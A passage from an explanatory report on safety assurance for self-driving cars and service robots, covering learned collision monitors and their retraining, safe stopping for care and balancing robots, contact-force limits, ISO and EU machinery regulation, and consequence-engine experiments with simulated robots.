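With the 5% threshold, the monitor raised an alarm in most of the harmless runs too. Requiring three alarming frames in a row reduced the highway figure only from 42 to 39. The monitor might be useful for slowing a car slightly, but it is far from ready to trigger emergency stops. Some of the early warnings may have been false alarms that happened to precede a collision, since the median highway warning time of 4.2 seconds is longer than the three seconds the monitor was trained to predict.

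Cheng and colleagues then improve the monitor through a process they call self-evolution. Software looks for simulated situations in which the monitor's predictions were most wrong, generates more like them, and retrains the monitor on the results. The team compared this with two other ways of using the same six hours. The table shows the share of dangerous frames each monitor detected with the 5% threshold.

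| Further training | Highway | Intersection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.9% | 64.8% |
| Random situations | 42.6% | 69.5% |
| Situations chosen to cause collisions | 39.9% | 65.8% |
| Situations chosen to expose the monitor's errors | 56.4% | 75.0% |

Searching for the monitor's errors worked best in both situations. But the evidence comes from one simulator, and Cheng and colleagues did not test whether a car could use the warnings to avoid the collisions.

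### What assures a monitor that keeps learning?

The highway results also show why developers can't assume that more training makes a monitor safer. Two of the three kinds of further training reduced the share of dangerous frames it detected.

A developer can avoid relying on outdated test results by treating each retrained monitor as new software. The monitor in the car stays fixed while engineers train a copy elsewhere. They test the copy on every danger that earlier versions detected and on new situations not used in its training. They can also run it silently in the fleet to compare its alarms with those of the current version. This takes time, so the fleet can't get a monitor trained on a new danger the same day a car encounters it.

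The design can also limit the damage from a bad update. If the learned monitor can slow the car but can't switch off a conventional backup, the backup stays in place even when an update makes the monitor miss dangers. An update that makes the monitor too sensitive will cause needless stops, which are usually less dangerous.

Engineers need to take extra care when retraining changes both the perception system and what the monitor classifies as familiar, as it may in the Cage. An alarm can then disappear because the perception system has learned to recognise something, or only because the monitor now classifies it as familiar. Engineers have to test the perception system directly to find out which.

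### Can the regress of monitors end?

A monitor can fail, and so can any monitor added to check it. *Monitoring ROS2* (2022) warns that errors in a robot's monitors can threaten its whole mission. It describes tools that translate requirements from structured English into formal logic and then into monitor code. This removes many opportunities for programming mistakes, but if a requirement is wrong, the resulting monitor will check for the wrong thing.

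Bloomfield and Rushby end the series with a conventional component that engineers understand almost completely. It needs no further monitor if analysis, proof and testing can justify confidence in it. Engineers still have to make assumptions, for example that the navigation system reports the drone's position correctly, but these are few enough to examine one by one.

For a drone that must stay in a fixed area, the last component can fully guard against the drone leaving it. In a city car, that component may be a radar and a brake, which can prevent some collisions but can't detect that a police officer has closed the road or that a school bus is letting children off. Nobody has a simple, provable checker for those situations, so the developer has to rely on statistical evidence about the learned components and on people who watch the safety performance indicators and have the authority to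 stop the fleet.

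## Service robots that work among people

A car can usually brake as a last resort, but a service robot may have no fallback that simple, because it may be supporting someone's weight or need its motors running to stay upright.

A driverless car should avoid touching pedestrians, but a robot that helps a man out of bed has to touch him, so its developer must argue that it does so with safe force and in safe places. A hospital corridor has no lanes or traffic lights to help the robot predict where people will go. Hospitals also differ in their doors, ramps and lifts, so test results from one may not apply to another.

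Fleets are also small. If 50 hospital robots each travel 10 kilometres a day for a year and injure nobody, they will have covered 182,500 kilometres. By the 3/*n* formula, this shows with 95% confidence only that they injure somebody no more than once in about 61,000 kilometres. Whether that is good enough is hard to judge, because there is no large record of how often human porters hurt people with trolleys. Robot developers therefore have to rely more on the design and less on comparisons with human performance like Waymo's.

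### When stopping causes the harm

A six-wheeled delivery robot stands still if somebody cuts its power, but a two-legged robot falls over. By a rough calculation, if a robot 1.6 metres tall toppled like a post, its head would hit the floor at about 25 km/h. A real one would probably crumple at the joints and land more slowly, but it could still badly hurt a child standing next to it.

It would be safer for the robot to keep its motors on, crouch away from anyone nearby, and then cut the power. But this takes time and needs a charged battery, working legs and an accurate sense of balance. If the fault that triggered the stop is in the balance sensor, the robot may be unable to crouch safely.

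A care robot has a similar problem even if it can't fall over. Suppose it is supporting 30 kilograms of a man's weight as he gets up from his bed. If its arms go limp, he falls, and if they lock, he is stuck half-standing with them under his ribs, perhaps until a nurse arrives. The robot needs to lower him back onto the bed and let go, so its minimal risk condition has to include the man's position as well as the robot's.

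A safety case for this robot would need evidence that it always has enough reserve power to lower him, that it has the bed's correct location, and that the emergency-stop button starts the lowering movement instead of cutting the power. York's SACE method includes a separate claim about safety outside the defined operating context, so the developer would also have to consider what happens if somebody has moved the bed.

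### How hard a robot may touch someone

When a robot arm hits a person, the peak force depends on the arm's speed, its effective mass and the stiffness of the person's flesh. If the flesh acts like a spring and the person doesn't move, the peak force is the speed multiplied by the square root of the product of effective mass and stiffness.

Suppose, using invented values, that the arm has an effective mass of 4 kilograms, the stiffness is 22.5 newtons per millimetre, and the developer has set a force limit of 150 newtons. At half a metre per second, the peak force is 0.5 × √(4 × 22,500), or 150 newtons. If the arm is carrying a 5-kilogram box, the force rises to 225 newtons. The robot would have to slow to a third of a metre per second to stay within the limit, and it will do so only if its self-model includes the box.

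A robot that hits a person with room to move pushes her away, and the force soon falls. If it traps her against a wall, its motors can keep pressing, so it has to detect the contact and back off. At the same force, a narrow edge also does more damage than a padded surface because it presses on a smaller area.

ISO/TS 15066, written for industrial robots that work beside people, sets limits on how hard a robot may press on or strike each part of the body. OEM Magazine reports that the 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, incorporates it. Applying the same limits to care robots would need its own justification, because a bump that a healthy warehouse worker hardly notices could tear the skin of a frail 90-year-old. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, a working draft of rules common to industrial and service robots, notes that service robots may be used with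 people of any age or ability.

### Which standard covers which robot

The standards divide robots mainly by where they work.

| Standard | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482:2014 | Personal care robots | Published, under revision |
| ISO 13482, second edition | Service robots in personal and commercial use | Final draft, still awaiting approval in June 2026 |
| ISO 10218:2025 | Industrial robots | Published |
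| ISO 25785-1 | Robots that balance actively, in workplaces closed to the public | Committee draft in June 2026 |
| ISO 25874 | Requirements common to industrial and service robots | Working draft in April 2026 |

The British standards body BSI says service robots have developed into many types since 2014, each with its own hazards. The revised ISO 13482, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, therefore has a wider scope than the first edition. It bases its requirements partly on the conditions for physical contact between robots and people, and adds information on functional safety. ISO registered the final draft for approval in July 2025. The draft is not intended for medical uses, so a robot that lifts patients may fall under rules for medical devices.

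Safety standards left out balancing robots for longer. The proposal for ISO 25785-1, published by the British trade body MTA, noted that these robots were already in use although no ISO safety standard covered them in industry. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excluded them, ISO 10218 did not address the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 did not apply to industrial sites.

The resulting draft, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It applies to the two-legged robot above only if the robot works where the public is excluded or has restricted access. If the same robot moves from a warehouse to a shopping centre, where the danger of falling is the same and children are present, the draft no longer applies and the developer has to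 turn to a standard such as ISO 13482.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) is law, unlike the ISO standards. It will replace the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. An amendment made this summer has not delayed that date, which EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) and a note from the Northern Ireland Assembly both still give.

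Some of the Regulation's requirements are difficult for a robot that needs power to stand. After a normal stop, the machine must cut the energy supply to its motors, but it may keep them powered during an "operational stop" if it monitors and maintains the stopped state. An emergency stop must not create additional risks, and it may trigger protective movements, which could include crouching or lowering a patient. A power failure must not lead to a hazardous situation, and nothing the machine is holding may fall. This requirement is probably the hardest to meet, since the robot would need a backup battery, or joints that lock or sink slowly when the power fails.

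The Regulation also forbids machines with "self-evolving behaviour" to act beyond their defined task and movement space. Their control systems must be designed to record data on the safety software's decisions and keep the data for a year, and people must be able to correct the machines at all times. According to the European Parliament, an outside body must assess safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour, as well as machines with such systems built in. It is less clear whether this covers a pedestrian detector that stops learning before the robot goes on sale. A manufacturer could argue that a fixed network isn't evolving, although a fixed network is no easier to specify than one that keeps learning.

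It is also unclear how the Regulation applies to pavement delivery robots. It covers road vehicles that have no specific EU law, but not the risks of their travelling on public roads. If a delivery robot counts as such a vehicle, the risk of it hitting a pedestrian may fall outside the Regulation.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the EU's AI Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026, moves machinery out of the part of the Act that applies directly to high-risk products. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028 (European Parliament and Council, 2026). Until AI standards exist under that regulation, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act to help show that they comply.

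Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* objects that this leaves a two-year gap. Its example is a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a worker and leaves no record of why. But the same amendment postponed the AI Act's requirements for AI in products to 2 August 2028, so keeping machinery under that Act would not have brought them in sooner. In the meantime, the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements will apply. Its rule on recording safety decisions will also apply if the braking system counts as self-evolving. The objection will be stronger if the Commission's new requirements are late or weak.

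### A robot that simulates before it acts

Mobile robots usually protect people by moving slowly, flashing lights and stopping when something is close. *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots* (2018), by Blum, Winfield and Hafner, points out that this leaves much of the work of avoiding a collision to the people. Their alternative is a *consequence engine*, a simulator inside the robot that tries out possible actions before the robot carries one out. It repeats this loop:

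1. A tracking system supplies the positions of the robot and everyone around it.
2. For each possible action, the simulator runs copies of the robot, the others and the room for about ten seconds of simulated time.
3. An evaluator checks whether the simulated paths lead to danger.
4. The safety logic starts with a score for how well each action serves the robot's task, and subtracts a large penalty if the action is dangerous.
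5. The robot carries out the action with the best score. Half a second later, the loop starts again.

The engine is a kind of runtime monitor. A Robohub article describes it as a governor that runs beside the robot's controller and rules out certain actions. Because the engine also simulates other people, it can detect harm that the robot would cause by doing nothing. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) gives the example of failing to intercept somebody heading for danger.

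Computing power limits how much the robot can simulate. In Blum and colleagues' set-up, the simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so it could simulate 30 actions of ten seconds each in half a second. They saved time by simulating only nearby goals and robots.

Looking much further ahead would not be justified even with more computing power. Prediction errors grow with time, and almost every action eventually leads to danger, so a robot that looked far enough ahead would reject every action and stand still, much like the freezing robot in a crowd. Blum and colleagues therefore varied the engine's prediction period between 7.5 and 15 seconds, shortening it when the engine predicted danger.

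The penalty is the same for every dangerous action, so if all the actions are dangerous, the robot picks the one that makes the most progress, even if another would be less harmful. A robot among people should rank dangerous actions by how much harm they could do.

### The robot that dithered

Winfield, Blum and Liu, in *Towards an ethical robot* (2014), used such a ranking to decide when a robot should put itself in a person's way. If every action leaves the person equally safe, the robot follows its normal rules. Otherwise it takes the action that is safest for the person, even if that means a collision.

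*Experiments designing an ethical robot* (Winfield, Robohub, 2014) describes a test of whether a robot could keep a person from falling into a hole. The hole was an area of floor that the robot's software treated as a hole, and a second robot played a person heading for it without noticing. The first robot left its own route and moved in front of the second, which triggered the second robot's collision avoidance and turned it away. This worked in every run.

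The researchers then added a third robot, which also played a person heading for the hole. They gave the first robot no rule for choosing between the two "people" because they thought ethicists, not engineers, should write such a rule.

| Result with two robots in danger | Runs |
|---|---|
| Saved both | 3 |
| Saved one | 16 |
| Saved neither | 14 |
| Total | 33 |

The robot saved only a third of the robots in danger (22 of 66). Winfield found from the videos that it sometimes started towards one, detected the other and turned round, which left it too little time to save either.

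Since there was time to save one, even choosing at random and sticking to the choice should have done better than dithering. An engineer could reduce the dithering by making the robot keep to its first choice unless another became better by a clear margin. If the margin were too large, however, the robot might continue with a hopeless rescue while it could still help somebody else.

The successful rescues also relied on an accurate model of others. The robots standing in for people turned away when something got close, but a real person might trip over the rescuing robot, or step round it and carry on towards the hole.

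### Crossing a crowded corridor

Blum, Winfield and Hafner tested the engine on an ordinary safety problem. A small wheeled robot had to travel two metres along a one-metre-wide corridor while five similar robots moved around in it, standing in for people absorbed in their phones. The researchers counted the robot as in danger whenever another robot came within 22 centimetres of it. For comparison, they ran the same trials with a robot that headed straight for the goal and used infrared sensors to avoid obstacles a few centimetres away. Each version made 54 runs with real robots and 88 in simulation.

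| Average per run | Simple avoidance | Consequence engine |
|---|---|---|
| Real robots: share of time in danger | 25.2% | 2.0% |
| Real robots: distance | 1.93 m | 2.65 m |
| Real robots: time | 19.6 s | 31.6 s |
| Simulation: share of time in danger | 22.3% | 0.35% |
| Simulation: distance | 1.93 m | 2.45 m |
| Simulation: time | 25.3 s | 35.8 s |

With real robots, the engine cut the share of time in danger by about 92%, but the trip took 61% longer. In a hospital, the added safety would often justify the longer trip.

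The comparison favours the engine, however, because the engine received every robot's position from a motion-capture system, while the simpler robot had only its short-range sensors and was not programmed to keep 22 centimetres away. Some of the improvement may come from better information and a different goal. A fairer test would compare the engine with a robot that received the same positions and kept its distance without simulating anything. "Danger" also means only that another robot was close, and the simpler robot's sensors still prevented collisions.

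The engine also had an unusually good model of others, because its simulator ran the same control code as the real robots around it. A robot in a hospital would have no equivalent code for predicting what visitors will do. Blum and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept and propose more sophisticated models of people for later work.

### Errors inside the simulation

A consequence engine can compare 30 actions and still choose badly if the same error affects all of them. Suppose a laundry robot's self-model includes its empty weight but not today's load. The simulated robot stops in half a metre, while the real one needs a metre. The engine may choose to cross in front of a nurse because the robot can stop in time in every simulation.

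Blum and colleagues measured such an error in a separate test by comparing 489 seconds of real movement with the simulator's predictions. They concluded that a rotation of about 3 degrees in the motion-capture system's coordinates probably caused more of the error than the simulator did. Over a metre, that rotation shifts the predicted position by about 5 centimetres, nearly a quarter of the safety distance.

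An error in predicting what people will do can make a dangerous action look safe or a safe one look dangerous. If the robot's simulation predicts that an old man with a walking frame will step aside, the robot may pass close to him. If the simulation instead allows for the chance that he might lurch in any direction, the robot may stay behind him all the way down the corridor.

Rerunning the simulation every half second corrects some errors, because predictions improve as people get closer. But this engine discards its old simulations, so it can't detect that its predictions about the same man have been wrong ten times in a row. Confidence-aware prediction compares past predictions with what the person did. The same comparison would let this robot leave the man more room when its predictions about him have been wrong.

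The experiment also showed that testing only in simulation can make a robot seem much safer than it is. Robots with the engine spent nearly six times as much of their time in danger in the real corridor as in simulation. In the simulated runs, the simulator acted as both the robot's internal model and the world outside it, so the two shared many errors.

Simulation also requires more computation when two such robots meet. According to Robohub's *The pedestrian experiment* (2018), nearly all the earlier experiments had only one robot with an internal model. If each robot simulates 30 actions, a robot that models the other would need about 30 inner simulations for each of its own, or 900 in all, before considering that the other might be simulating it.

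*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) takes first steps towards formally verifying a consequence engine, using the experiment with the hole. It covers a laboratory design and is not a safety case for a robot in service. Formal verification suits the part of the engine that selects an action, because the selection rule is short and precise. A proof could show that the robot always selects the action with the least unsafe predicted outcome, but not that the predictions are right.

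### Robots that follow spoken instructions

Vision-language-action models can control robot arms as well as drive cars. They are attractive because a robot using one might carry out tasks its developers never listed, such as "clear the table, but leave Grandad's glasses". This is hard to reconcile with the Machinery Regulation's requirement that a self-evolving machine keep to its defined task. A developer could define the task broadly, as "household help", but would then need safety evidence for a huge range of actions.

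Success rates are weak evidence of physical safety. Suppose a robot tries to hand a patient 100 cups of tea. It completes 95 handovers but scrapes the patient's arm in two of them. In the other five attempts, it drops the cup on an empty table. A test that records only completion would score the robot at 95%, with the five harmless drops counted as failures and the two injuries as successes. Gu and colleagues' SAFE detector learns from successful and failed attempts, so it has the same limitation unless the developer labels harm separately from failure.

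Tests therefore need to record contact force, speed and what the robot spills or drops on people, as well as whether it finishes the job. They should include people who move unexpectedly. They should also include both dangerous and safe instructions, as Yu and colleagues' safety case for cars does, because a care robot that refuses to help a man sit down can hurt him too.

Robots are easier to make safe than cars in one respect. Sensors in a robot arm's joints can measure contact directly, so a conventional monitor can limit force and speed without recognising a person. But the monitor would not stop a robot from handing scalding tea to someone whose hands shake, because doing so breaks no force limit. To avoid that harm, the robot has to predict from the way the person moves that he will spill the tea.
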